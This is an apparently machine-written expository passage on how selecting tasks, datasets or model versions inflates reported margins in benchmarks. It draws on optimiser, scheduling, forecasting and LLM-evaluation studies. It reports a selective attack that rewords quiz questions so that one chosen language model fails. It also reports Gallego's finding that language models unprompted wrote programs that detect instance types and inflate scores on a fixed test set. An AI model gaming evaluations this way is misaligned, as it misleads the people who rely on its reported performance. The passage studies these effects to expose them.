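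Coleman and Krishnamachari repeated the search on programs that scientists actually run, because tiny random instances are easy to dismiss as unrealistic. They kept the structure of the jobs fixed and restricted job lengths, data sizes and computer speeds to the ranges recorded in real runs. They also compared only six algorithms, because these programs are much larger. One program, srasearch, works with archives of genetic sequences. When sending data took little time compared with computing, every algorithm except FastestNode, which runs everything on the fastest computer, did very well on ordinary srasearch instances. The search still found an instance on which WBA, one of the five that had done well, took thousands of times longer than FastestNode.

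Other reversals were milder. HEFT took about 20% longer than MaxMin on one srasearch instance, and MaxMin took about 11% longer than HEFT on another. CPoP looked safe on srasearch, where the worst ratio found against it was 1.15. On blast, which compares biological sequences, it generally did poorly, and in one case it took 1,000 times as long as WBA. Even a careful worst-case study of one application was thus a poor guide to the next. Coleman and Krishnamachari suggest that designers of scheduling systems run several algorithms, such as the three whose combined worst case is least bad. This is a sensible use of such a table, and it doesn't require choosing a single best algorithm.

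### Formulas that favour one of two optimisers

Ono and colleagues used a language model, Llama 3.3-70B, to change the tasks. Their system, LLM-EBG, writes formulas in five variables, each between −1 and 1. The target was the genetic algorithm in ten searches and differential evolution in another ten. Each search kept 10 formulas at a time and ran for 20 generations.

The search minimised the target's share of the ranks plus a penalty. The share is 0.256 when all 20 of the target's runs beat all 20 of the rival's. The penalty was ten times any amount by which the target's best value fell below zero.

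Eight of the ten searches for the genetic algorithm and nine of the ten for differential evolution reached the minimum. The successful searches for the genetic algorithm reached it between generations 1 and 13. One search for differential evolution had a perfect formula in its starting population.

The penalty accounts for most of the failed searches. One of the two failed searches for the genetic algorithm ended with a score of 0.259, on a formula where the algorithm won every pairing but reached a value just below zero. (The published table prints the value as −3.38 × 10⁴, but the score fits only −3.38 × 10⁻⁴.) Counting that search, nine of the ten searches for the genetic algorithm ended with a formula on which it won every pairing. The failed search for differential evolution ended with a score of 7.64, of which 7.36 was penalty.

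Llama tended to keep the beginning of a formula and change or extend the end. Most often it altered constants and variable numbers or added new terms, so the formulas could become long. One that favours the genetic algorithm has a dozen terms, including a product of five sines and a product of five cosines. On that formula, differential evolution settled early on poor solutions, while the genetic algorithm kept finding better ones. Llama also did not always follow its instructions. Cosine isn't on the prompt's list of permitted operations, yet both formulas that Ono and colleagues print in full contain it. Their validity check looked for infinite and complex results but did not enforce the list.

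Ono and colleagues measured features of each formula, such as how much its steepness varies between directions, and compared them with the features of a standard collection of test functions. Although the new formulas look unusual, many were similar to three functions already in the collection, two of which are much steeper in some directions than in others.

### How much the feedback loop contributed

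To test whether the loop mattered, Ono and colleagues produced formulas in three other ways, each with 200 evaluations per search. The first was random prompting, in which they gave Llama the same starting formula as its only example every time and kept the best of the 200 results. The second was genetic programming, which randomly changes formulas without a language model. The third was HFEBG, an older tool that adjusts the settings of a fixed generator whose landscapes consist of 30 smooth peaks. The table shows how many searches out of ten reached the minimum score.

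| How the formulas were produced | For the genetic algorithm | For differential evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Llama with selection and feedback | 8 | 9 |
| Llama with random prompting | 3 | 10 |
| Genetic programming | 0 | 10 |
| HFEBG | 4 | 0 |

Differential evolution is usually the better optimiser on problems of this kind, and formulas on which it won every pairing were easy to find. Random prompting and genetic programming both found them every time. Someone who wants to promote the generally stronger method therefore only needs to generate a couple of hundred tasks and choose one on which it wins every pairing.

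The loop made a difference when the weaker method was the target, succeeding in 8 searches against 3 for random prompting. Ono and colleagues take this as evidence that the language model exploits the search history. But the numbers are small. Given 11 successes in 20 searches, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 7% of the time, though their own one-sided test, which compares the scores themselves, gives p = 0.014. Random prompting also removed both the selection of good formulas and their use as examples, so the comparison supports the loop as a whole but doesn't show how much of the gain came from Llama understanding why the selected formulas had succeeded.

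The penalty for formulas that dip below zero also complicates the comparison. In one of the random searches for the genetic algorithm, that algorithm lost all 400 pairings on the best-scoring formula. A rank share can't be worse than that, so each of the other 199 formulas must have been just as one-sided or carried a penalty. Random prompting may have failed partly because its formulas dipped below zero, and not only because they suited the wrong optimiser.

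Genetic programming failed differently, with five of its ten searches for the genetic algorithm ending in an even split, a score of exactly 0.5. Three of the ten ended with a constant, such as abs(sinh(2)), which has the same value whatever the optimisers do. One would expect this drift towards ties from a search that starts from a losing position. Even when genetic programming succeeded for differential evolution, its formulas used only 2.3 of the five variables on average, whereas Llama's used all five without being told to. Ono and colleagues caution that 200 evaluations is very few for genetic programming, so these failures don't mean that it can't find formulas that favour the genetic algorithm.

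HFEBG had the opposite pattern, with four successes for the genetic algorithm and none for differential evolution, even though Ono and colleagues left out the penalty when they scored it. They attribute this to the limited variety of landscapes its generator can produce. As in Oltean's experiment, restricting the form of the tasks made one direction easy and the other hard. A reader who knows that a fixed program generated the tasks, but not what it can generate, can't tell which method it suits.

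### Perfect scores with almost no lead

Three of the 17 perfect scores in the main experiment came from formulas on which the two optimisers' best values agree to three significant figures. In the search mentioned earlier for formulas favouring the genetic algorithm, both optimisers reached 0.270. They also matched in two searches for formulas favouring differential evolution, at 0.161 in one and 0.148 in the other.

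The first of these cases shows that a perfect rank score can mean little in practice. The genetic algorithm's worst run beat the best run of differential evolution, and the best results of both round to 0.270, so all 20 results of the genetic algorithm and the best result of differential evolution lie within 0.001 of one another. The published table gives only the best values, so it doesn't show whether the other 19 runs of differential evolution were almost as good or far worse.

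Another search ended with the same score on a formula where the genetic algorithm reached 0.0127 and differential evolution got no lower than 0.518. Perfect scores with nearly equal best values are not rare. When random prompting produced formulas for differential evolution, ten received perfect scores, and for five of those the two algorithms' best values were equal as printed or differed by 0.0001.

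### Searches aimed at language models

The best-known searches for tasks that test language models had other goals than making one model win. Li and colleagues wanted quiz topics that reveal something existing tests miss. Their system, AutoBencher, scored a topic as

novelty + difficulty + 10 × separation.

Difficulty is one minus the best model's accuracy, and separation is the average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean. Novelty is one minus the rank correlation between the models' actual accuracies and those predicted by a regression on older tests. A topic on which a usually strong model does badly therefore scores high on novelty. To keep the topics important, Li and colleagues accepted a knowledge topic only if its Wikipedia article had at least 500,000 views.

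In economics, the search selected Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. Gemini Pro, which ranked sixth on average among 17 models on existing economics tests, came 16th on Fordism, while OpenChat-3.5 rose from eighth to second. On the history topic of secret societies, Gemini Pro again fell from sixth to 16th, and GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from seventh to third. These models are now old, but the size of the changes in rank is still informative. Nobody was trying to promote OpenChat, yet the search found a respectable topic, with about half a million page views, that OpenChat's makers could have used in advertising.

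As with the formulas, selection alone accounted for much of the increase in novelty. The human-made economics tests had a novelty of 0.13. When Li and colleagues asked for topics without showing earlier accuracies and then picked the best, novelty rose to 0.34. When they included the accuracies, it reached 0.43. The two figures for generated topics have uncertainties of 0.06 and 0.10, so the extra gain from feedback is less certain than the gain from selection.

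BeTaL, a system by Dsouza and colleagues, searches for task settings that bring a model's accuracy close to a target, and its objective involves no comparison with a rival. They tested o4-mini with targets of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%, running each search for ten rounds. On the airline customer-service tasks, settings found with o4-mini gave comparable results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dsouza and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks measure general ability rather than one model's quirks. Someone searching for a large margin over a rival would be looking for those quirks.

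In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) came closest to searching for a misleading comparison, which they did to expose the risk. They looked for small wording changes to multiple-choice questions that would make one chosen model fail while other models still answered correctly. Ordinary wording changes tended to lower every model's score somewhat. When the search also required the other models to stay right, in several cases the chosen model's score fell while the others' scores mostly held, which can be enough to change a ranking. Attempts to raise the chosen model's score worked less well, as the gain was small and one of the other models lost much more than the chosen one gained.

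The evidence comes from 285 questions and a few small open models, the largest with about 11 billion parameters, and some of the reported results come from a single subject, college chemistry. It shows that differences in wording can favour one model over another, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be for the strongest current models.

### Small comparisons and few tests on fresh tasks

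The searches described here for tasks that favour one method all compared two methods at a time. Most of the tasks were tiny, either formulas with one, two or five variables or a few jobs on a few computers. Ono and colleagues expect formulas with more variables to cause trouble, because they make the prompts longer or the resulting problems too smooth. They also ran each optimiser with one fixed configuration, so their formulas favour a particular genetic algorithm over a particular version of differential evolution. It is unknown whether better settings would close the gap.

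Ono and colleagues' perfect scores are very unlikely to be due to luck in the runs. If two optimisers were equally good on a formula, all 20 runs of one would beat all 20 runs of the other about once in 138 billion attempts, and a search tries only 200 formulas. The genetic algorithm is therefore more reliable on the formulas where it won every pairing. But Ono and colleagues did not test whether it also wins on similar formulas outside the search, such as ones with slightly different constants.

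Coleman and Krishnamachari also ran their algorithms on ordinary datasets, and the results often disagreed with those from the instances that the search found. This comparison is a useful warning, but it doesn't show how much a bad instance would have to change before the usual ranking returns. If every nearby instance gives the same result, the scheduler has a weakness that some users will meet, but an isolated bad instance would matter much less.

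A result is easier to check on fresh tasks when the search returns a recipe instead of a single task, since anyone can use the recipe to make more. Li and colleagues used 50 questions to choose a topic, then generated a new set of 300 to 500 questions on it. They also had people write questions on the chosen topics, and these too were harder and more novel than existing tests. So the odd rankings were not accidents of a few questions or of one language model's style. However, they apply only to Fordism, not to economics as a whole.

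Dsouza and colleagues likewise used their best settings to generate a larger set of new tasks. Their search had covered nine combinations of three designer models and three kinds of task. During the search, the best settings missed the requested accuracy by an average of 4.7 percentage points across the nine combinations. On the new tasks, the average miss was 8.7 points, and the miss was larger in eight of the nine combinations. The uncertainty in each combination is wide, but an increase is what one would expect when a search picks the best of ten noisy measurements.

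Neither follow-up tests the choice of topic or settings, because the fresh tasks were generated using the ones the search had already selected. When Li and colleagues repeated their economics search with more randomness in the language model's output, the search selected rare-earth trade disputes instead of Fordism, and the two topics had similar scores for novelty and difficulty.

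## How much the search adds to the reported margin

A search keeps a task because the measured margin on it is large. Some of that margin may be luck, which disappears when someone reruns the same methods on the same task. Some may be a real advantage that the target method has on this task but not on most others. Neither shows which method is better across the family of tasks that a claim covers.

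For any task t, the margin splits into three parts:

measured margin(t) = family average + task advantage(t) + noise(t).

A task's true margin is its average margin over an unlimited number of random seeds. The family average is the mean true margin over all tasks in the family, and the task advantage is the true margin on t minus that average. The noise is the amount that the particular seeds used add to the true margin. The task advantage and the noise both average zero across randomly drawn tasks, but both tend to be positive across tasks that a search picked for their large margins, because a high value of either makes a task more likely to be picked.

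Rerunning the methods with new seeds replaces the old noise with new noise that averages zero, but the task still favours the chosen method. Removing that advantage requires tasks chosen without regard to the search or its results. In the bag-packing example, none of the methods involved chance, so the noise was zero and every rerun would have given the same 44-point winning margin.

### The best of 200 tasks

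Suppose the target method trails its rival by 2 points on average over the family. Its true margin varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 5 points, so it is truly better on about a third of them. The noise has a standard deviation of 3 points. The true margin and the noise are independent and normally distributed. The search draws 200 tasks at random from the family, measures the margin once on each, and reports the largest.

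The variances of independent quantities add, so the measured margins have a variance of 25 + 9 = 34 and a standard deviation of √34, or 5.83 points.

The next step is to find how far the largest of 200 normal draws lies above the average. Any of the n draws can be the largest, and the other n − 1 must then fall below it, so the expected maximum in standard deviations is

n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability of a draw below x. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the general version of this integral for the draw of any rank. For n = 200 the answer is about 2.75, so the expected best measured margin is

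−2 + 2.75 × 5.83 ≈ +14.

This is 16 points above the family average. The search looked only at the sum of task advantage and noise, and when two independent normal quantities have a large sum, each accounts on average for a share equal to its share of the variance. The task advantage therefore supplies 25/34 of the 16 points, or about 11.8, and noise supplies the other 4.2. With new seeds, the expected margin on the same task is

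−2 + (25/34) × 16 ≈ +10.

On a fresh task drawn at random from the family, it is −2.

Rerunning the winning task would reduce the margin from 14 points to 10. The result mostly holds up on that task, but the method is still 2 points worse on average across the task family, which a reader who reran only the winning task could miss. Testing on a single fresh task wouldn't reliably reveal the deficit either, because the method would come out ahead about 37% of the time. The mean over 100 fresh tasks would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, small enough to make a 2-point deficit fairly clear.

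Reporting a suite of tasks instead of one reduces these numbers, but not by much. The ten largest of 200 normal draws average about 2.04 standard deviations above the mean. The ten best tasks therefore have an expected average margin of about +10 as measured and about +7 with new seeds. The same calculation for other numbers of candidates gives:

| Candidate tasks | Best task, as reported | Best task, new seeds | Ten best, as reported | Ten best, new seeds |
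|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +7.0 | +4.6 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| 50 | +11.1 | +7.6 | +6.0 | +3.9 |
| 200 | +14.0 | +9.8 | +9.9 | +6.7 |
| 1,000 | +16.9 | +11.9 | +13.4 | +9.3 |
| 10,000 | +20.5 | +14.5 | +17.5 | +12.4 |

The expected margin on a fresh random task is −2 in every row. With ten candidates, a suite of ten includes them all, so there is no selection and the average is right. The numbers rise quickly at first and then slowly, with the best reported margin gaining 7 points between 10 and 200 tasks but only 6.5 more between 200 and 10,000. Even with two candidates, the one with the higher reported margin has a slightly positive true margin on average.

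For other numbers of candidates, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula for the expected maximum, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, and another for the standard deviation of the maximum, which is about 0.4 for n = 200. The best margins from different searches of this size would therefore vary around +14 with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points.

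### More seeds make the search better at selecting

Running each method more often during the search would make the reported margin more reproducible but slightly less representative. If the search used four times as many seeds per task, the standard deviation of the noise would halve to 1.5 points. The best reported margin would fall from +14.0 to +12.3, which is closer to the selected task's true margin. But that true margin would rise from +9.8 to about +11.2, because a search with less noise is better at finding tasks that really favour the target.

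*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) applies the same split to a company that tests many private versions of a chatbot on a public ranking and publishes only the best. Each version's score is an average, plus a real difference in quality, plus noise from a limited number of user votes. Collecting more votes removes only the noise. The expected gain from picking the best of N versions then settles at a level set by the real differences, which the paper puts at √(2 ln N) standard deviations. (That is a rough approximation. At N = 200 it gives 3.26 instead of 2.75, which would turn the +14 above into +17.)

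When a company picks the best version of its chatbot, the real difference is in the product, so people who use the published version get the better quality. But when someone picks the best task for a method, the real difference is in the task, so people who use the method on other problems get nothing from it.

Even when benchmark tasks are not hand-picked, the model that comes first has usually had some luck with which tasks the benchmark contains. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much this luck inflates the top score in rankings of language models. They repeatedly drew smaller samples of a benchmark's tasks, found the winner on each sample, and measured how far its score there exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled this excess to the full number of tasks to get their estimate.

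On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 entries and 500 tasks, the two leaders tied at 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 percentage points. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. On a benchmark with 50 tasks, the estimate was 3.9 points. Halving this inflation requires about four times as many tasks. Xu and colleagues assume that the tasks are a random sample from the population of interest, and state that selective reporting can add further bias. Their correction would therefore not reduce the task advantage in a searched suite.

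### A learning actor can do better than random draws

The 200-task calculation assumes that every task is drawn independently from the same family. In a search loop, the actor instead writes variations on tasks that have already favoured the chosen method. This can produce larger margins from the same number of tests, provided that the method keeps most of its advantage on the variations.

Suppose the search uses its first 100 tests on random tasks. The best one has an expected true margin of +8.8. The actor then writes 100 variations on it, whose true margins scatter around the parent's with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best variation has an expected measured margin of +17.8 and an expected true margin of +11.5, compared with +14.0 and +9.8 for the best of 200 random tasks. If the actor then wrote 100 variations on that one, and they scattered as widely, the best would have an expected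 true margin of +14.3 after 300 tests. Random drawing would need nearly 10,000 tasks to reach the same true margin.

The gain depends entirely on variations keeping the margin of the task they came from. If they fell back halfway to the family average, the best of the first hundred would have a measured margin of only +12.4, and continuing to draw tasks at random would have worked better. Progress must also slow eventually, because scores have limits and a good task idea has only so many useful variations.

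When Ono and colleagues searched for formulas that favour the weaker genetic algorithm, their loop reached a perfect score more often than random prompting did. But the median score for random prompting was 0.276, so the genetic algorithm won at least 384 of the 400 pairings on the best formula from a typical search. Most of the effect therefore did not require any learning. Even the independent draws may have been biased towards the genetic algorithm, since the prompt asked for problems on which it does better. In the example above, such a prompt would raise the average from −2 before the search selected anything.

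Real margins may also not be normally distributed. If a few tasks produce enormous gaps, as in the scheduling instances where one algorithm took a thousand times as long as another, the largest of 200 margins can be much more than 2.75 standard deviations above the mean. Similar tasks have the opposite effect, because 200 variations on one idea offer fewer distinct chances of a large margin than 200 unrelated tasks do. The numbers in the table are therefore rough estimates.

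### Why a significance test on the selected tasks does not help

Papers often report a margin with a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no true difference. In the example, the measured margins on the ten best tasks average about +10 points, with a standard deviation of around 2. An ordinary t-test on these margins gives a p-value below one in a million. With new seeds the margins are smaller and more scattered, but the p-value would typically still be about 0.001.

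The target wins on these ten tasks by almost 7 points on average, and the test correctly detects this difference. But the test supports a conclusion about the whole family only if the ten tasks are a random sample from it, and the search chose them based on their results.

A standard correction for multiple testing, such as multiplying each p-value by 200 to allow for the number of tasks tried, doesn't solve this. It guards against mistaking noise for a true win on a particular task, but a task where the method has a large enough true advantage will still pass, as it should.

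Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, calculated how unreliable ordinary significance tests become when a researcher picks datasets by their results. They assumed that a new algorithm's improvement is normally distributed across datasets with a mean of zero. If the researcher can report just one dataset, the chance of finding one that passes the test at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, where n is the number of datasets tried. For 20 datasets, the chance is 64%.

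Requiring more datasets makes it easier for a false claim to reach significance. Suppose the researcher always reports the best third of the datasets tried. The average improvement on them is about 1.1 standard deviations, however many there are. But the average needed for significance at the 5% level is 1.645/√m standard deviations for m reported datasets, which falls from 0.52 for ten datasets to 0.16 for a hundred.

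Komiyama and Maehara also compared two methods on 66 real classification datasets. Logistic regression (a simple linear method) scored 0.13 lower on average than gradient-boosted trees, on a scale where 0 means always guessing the most common class and 1 means no errors. Reporting only the five datasets that most favoured logistic regression made it look better than the trees, with a p-value of about 0.0026. When they compared those five with five datasets drawn at random, a test detected the selection in 959 of 1,000 trials.

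A test can allow for the selection by comparing the reported average with the average that selection alone would produce if the methods were equally good over the family. In the running example, the ten best of 200 tasks would then average +11.9. The reported +9.9 is lower, so it gives no reason to believe that the target is better. This is the right comparison, but Komiyama and Maehara point out that the reader has to know how many datasets the researcher chose from, and that the test misses many modest but real improvements. The test also assumes independent draws, so a learning actor could pass it even if the target is no better.

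### Tuning a method to a fixed set of tasks

A developer can also vary the method instead of the tasks, trying version after version on one fixed test set and keeping whatever scores better. The score can then rise without any improvement on other tasks. The theory of adaptive data analysis, where "adaptive" means that each attempt may depend on the results of earlier ones, gives an upper limit on this rise.

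*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a simple counting argument. If all the feedback a developer has received fits into k bits, or k yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2ᵏ possible feedback histories. A strategy that responds to feedback is therefore no riskier than a fixed list of attempts with one entry for each possible history.

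Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, turns this into a bound for programs that a language model improves in a loop. Suppose the test set consists of N instances drawn independently from the population of interest, and scores span a range of B. For a single method fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the measured score exceeds the true one by more than r to exp(−2Nr²/B²). Counting every possible history, and the starting method, gives at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ methods, so the probability that any of their scores is inflated by more than r is at most

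2ᵏ⁺¹ exp(−2Nr²/B²).

Setting this equal to a small probability β and solving for r gives

r = B √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N ).

For large k, the bound grows like √(k/N), so quadrupling the feedback doubles the possible inflation and quadrupling the number of test instances halves it. The √k factor is related to the slow growth in the table above, where the best of n normal draws rises roughly like √(ln n). With k bits of feedback, n becomes 2ᵏ, so ln n is proportional to k.

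Gallego calculates how many test instances a ten-round loop needs to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the score is inflated by no more than a tenth of its range. It needs about 530 if each round returns only whether the new version beat the old one, and about 67,000 if each round returns three full-precision numbers.

Inflation of this order can happen. Gallego describes a population with 12 equally common kinds of instance and a test set of 48 instances. Each kind appears four times on average, but some appear more often by chance. The developer pairs up the kinds and, for each pair, submits a program that does better on one kind and equally worse on the other. From the program's score, the developer can tell which of the two is more common in the test set. After six comparisons, the developer can write a program that favours the more common kind in every pair. This program's gains and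 losses cancel exactly over the population, but in Gallego's simulation it scored about 14 points out of 100 too high on the test set. The method requires programs that can detect which kind of instance they are working on, and Gallego found that language models wrote such programs without being asked to cheat.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a similar attack on machine-learning competition leaderboards. A contestant submits k sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. The vote's advantage over guessing grows like √(k/n) on the n test examples used for the leaderboard, but it does no better than guessing on any other examples. For k submissions chosen without using earlier scores, the leaderboard's error would grow only like √(log k/n).

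These are worst cases. Blum and Hardt also examined a real photo-rating competition with 1,785 valid submissions and a public leaderboard based on 3,600 examples. The 50 leading submissions generally scored slightly worse on the public data than on the private test data. Many rounds of feedback can seriously inflate results, but the inflation may be far smaller for ordinary contestants.

The bound covers a method tuned to a fixed pool of tasks because the pool was drawn from the population before tuning began. The developer can then exploit only chance differences between the pool and the population, which shrink as the pool grows. A task search breaks this assumption because it uses the scores to build the pool. The resulting pool is a sample of the tasks that favour the target method, and enlarging it only makes the estimate for those tasks more precise.

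In the running example, a search could instead test 200,000 tasks and publish the best 5%, a suite of 10,000. The average margin would be about +10 as reported and +6.8 with new seeds, almost the same as for the ten best of 200. The usual standard error would be tiny, but the target would still be 2 points worse on the family.

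## What selective evaluation by people has done to rankings

Researchers could choose favourable tasks by hand long before a program could do it for them, and several studies have measured how much this can change a ranking. In some, researchers deliberately made a poor method win and recorded how they did it. In others, they used the results of a finished benchmark to count how many methods could have come first with a different choice of tasks. It is much harder to measure how often published papers rely on such selection, because researchers rarely report the comparisons they leave out.

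### An invented method that appeared to beat its rivals

In a preprint dated March 2022, Pawel and colleagues invented a regression method, the "adaptive importance elastic net" (AINET), in order to oversell it. AINET is a variant of the elastic net, which shrinks the weights of its variables towards zero to avoid fitting noise. AINET shrinks some weights more than others, depending on how useful each variable was to a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. They expected no gain over the ordinary elastic net on the data they planned to simulate, although the idea sounds sensible.

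They registered their plan before running the study. The task was to predict a yes-or-no outcome in 128 scenarios, with 2,000 simulated datasets for each. The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. AINET scored almost the same as the elastic net in every scenario, and worse than logistic regression, the standard simple method, in most of them.

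They then made three changes, one after another:

| Step | AINET's Brier score against its rivals | Reason a paper could give |
|---|---|---|
| Registered plan | Same as the elastic net, and worse than logistic regression in most scenarios | None needed |
| Simulate data with few relevant variables and a non-linear effect | Better than logistic regression in some scenarios, but little or no better than the elastic net | These data were part of the plan all along |
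| Drop the elastic net | Better than the remaining rivals in some scenarios but not all | The other rivals already cover simple, flexible and similar methods |
| Report only scenarios with few events per variable | Looks better overall, because the less favourable scenarios are gone | Journals want short papers, and the method is meant for data with many variables |

"Events per variable" is the number of times the outcome occurs in the data divided by the number of variables in the model. Pawel and colleagues plot the differences in Brier score instead of tabulating them, and the largest are only a few hundredths.

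Only the first change involved new data. The other two made AINET's lead look larger by leaving out results. Dropping the elastic net affected the conclusion most, because no other comparison showed that AINET's new idea added nothing. AINET did beat logistic regression on some of the new data, but the ordinary elastic net did about as well there, so the improvement came from shrinking the weights in general. The "similar" method that stayed in the comparison was an older variant called the adaptive elastic net, which had done worse than AINET in almost every scenario of the registered plan.

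### Choosing from results that already exist

Someone with a full table of results can select from it without running any new experiments. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (December 2024) tested how much this can improve a method's ranking. They ran 13 forecasting methods, from simple seasonal rules to large neural networks, on 13 datasets commonly used in forecasting papers. Then they looked for small groups of datasets on which each method would rank near the top.

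Papers on these methods typically report three to six datasets. With three datasets chosen to favour a particular method, seven of the 13 methods could come first and 12 could come in the top three. With four, six could come first and ten in the top three. Using six datasets gave more protection against a false winner, but ten methods could still reach the top three.

Two neural networks, Informer and TCN, benefited most clearly from the selective choice of datasets. Their ranks on individual datasets ranged from first to last, but someone could pick five datasets on which Informer came first overall, or six on which TCN did. In those selections, both finished above NHITS, which had one of the two best median ranks across all the datasets.

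Some of the methods that could come first deserve to, since one of the 13 has to be best on the full collection. The study also shows that selection has a limit, because no choice of four datasets could put the other seven methods first.

Rankings can depend just as much on the choice of tasks when nobody is trying to promote a method. In July 2021, Dehghani and colleagues recalculated the rankings of 55 language models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, using each of the 70 possible combinations of four tasks. Six different models came first, and the top three places were filled in almost 60 different ways.

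They also found that each of the three categories in a benchmark of 19 image tasks had a different winner among 32 models. On Long Range Arena, which tests how well models handle long inputs, leaving out one task sometimes changed the leader. Optimisation researchers have the same problem with their standard collections of test functions. *SELECTOR* (2022) reports that statistical comparisons of optimisers on one such collection were inconsistent with those on another.

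Dehghani and colleagues use the term "benchmark lottery" because a method's success depends partly on which tasks its field happens to have adopted. This dependence makes deliberate selection easier. If each of six models ranks first on some half of a respectable benchmark, a person promoting any one of them can report a half that looks respectable and puts that model first.

### Choices other than the tasks

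Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, examined how the rest of a study's design affects the ranking. They started from a published comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive, based on 18 datasets. They varied four choices:

- all 18 datasets, or one of eight subsets, such as those with many patients or few
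- two performance measures
- four ways to fill in a result when a method failed to run
- four ways to combine results across datasets.

This gives 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 versions of the same study, all of them defensible. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one version, and four more came second. The remaining method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, came third in one version even though it gives every patient the same prediction, regardless of their characteristics. Ten methods came last, or tied for last, at least once.

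The rankings were not arbitrary, however. A model that used only clinical information, such as the patient's age, came first or second in about half of the versions. A reader who saw all 288 versions would learn a good deal about which methods are dependable, but a paper normally reports only one.

Nießl and colleagues did not think an honest researcher would try every combination, so they also simulated a more realistic search. For each method, they started from the original design and went through the four choices in turn, keeping whichever option gave that method its best rank. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best rank across all 288 versions, and 11 needed no more than two changes. The performance measure and the datasets generally had the largest effects.

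The measure used for tuning can also affect results. In *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026) compared ten survival prediction methods on 49 datasets, tuning each method three times, for a different measure each time. Methods tuned to predict the time of an event accurately beat the Kaplan–Meier estimate on that measure 72% of the time. They did so about 50% of the time when tuned for either of the other measures. A researcher could therefore help a target method by tuning it for the measure in the final table and leaving its rivals tuned for something else.

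The choice of scoring rule can also amount to a hidden choice of tasks. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examines SWE-fficiency, a benchmark on which AI agents try to make software run faster. Under its leaderboard's rule, a few tasks where an agent achieves little speed-up can carry most of the weight in the agent's score. Two agents may then differ in rank because of a handful of severe failures among hundreds of tasks. A rule that gave those few tasks less weight would have much the same effect as dropping them.

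### Private tests on a public leaderboard

People can also select among versions of a method while the test stays the same. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, type a request, see answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The site scores each model from these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) reported that some companies tested many private versions of a model on the site and published the score of only one. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. They disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard.

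To measure the benefit, researchers submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the site's operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected to much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. It estimates that choosing the best of 50 versions adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. It also says that any company may test private versions under a policy public since March 2024, and that helping companies find their best model is good.

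The operators are right that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise. If the published ranges are 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But someone who publishes only the better of two identical copies' scores gains from that noise, by about 6 points on average with intervals this wide.

The paper's larger claimed gains are less certain. It reports a simulated benefit of about 100 points for ten versions in one place but about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena also objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily, and the result depends on that spread.

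When the versions really differ, users get the better model, which supports the operators' defence. But a model that suits the site's voters may not be better at other things. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on more Arena data raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a separate test based on Arena requests, but did little to improve its performance on other tasks. The operators reply that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed requests and a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show an equal gain on the Arena itself.

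The operators promised that if a company tested more than ten versions at once, they would label its score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. The new votes reduce the effect of luck, but the rejected versions' scores remain unpublished. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, had already complained that the operators' first reply did not address those hidden scores. He argued that hiding them also deprives the public of useful information about how well each company is doing.

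### Intention, habit and honest narrowing

A favourable set of tasks doesn't show that anyone meant to mislead. AINET and the truncated time series from the UCR archive are clear cases of intentional selection, because the researchers did it openly to make a point. In other cases, intent is hard to establish. Pawel and colleagues think most researchers who do such things act on hopes and unconscious bias, often under pressure to publish a new and better method.

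Habit can bias a comparison even when nobody looks at the scores before choosing the benchmarks. Dehghani and colleagues describe how reviewers come to expect results on certain benchmarks, which leads authors to use them whether or not they suit the question. For example, most tasks in GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, involve comparing two pieces of text, which favours models that can process both together. In forecasting, the team that created Informer released new datasets with it, and later papers on other methods adopted them. Using the customary benchmarks is no sign of bad faith, but it may make a method designed for different problems look worse than it is.

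In fields without such customs, researchers can instead end up fitting the benchmark to the method. Dehghani and colleagues give the example of recommender systems, where researchers have more freedom to choose their own datasets and measures.

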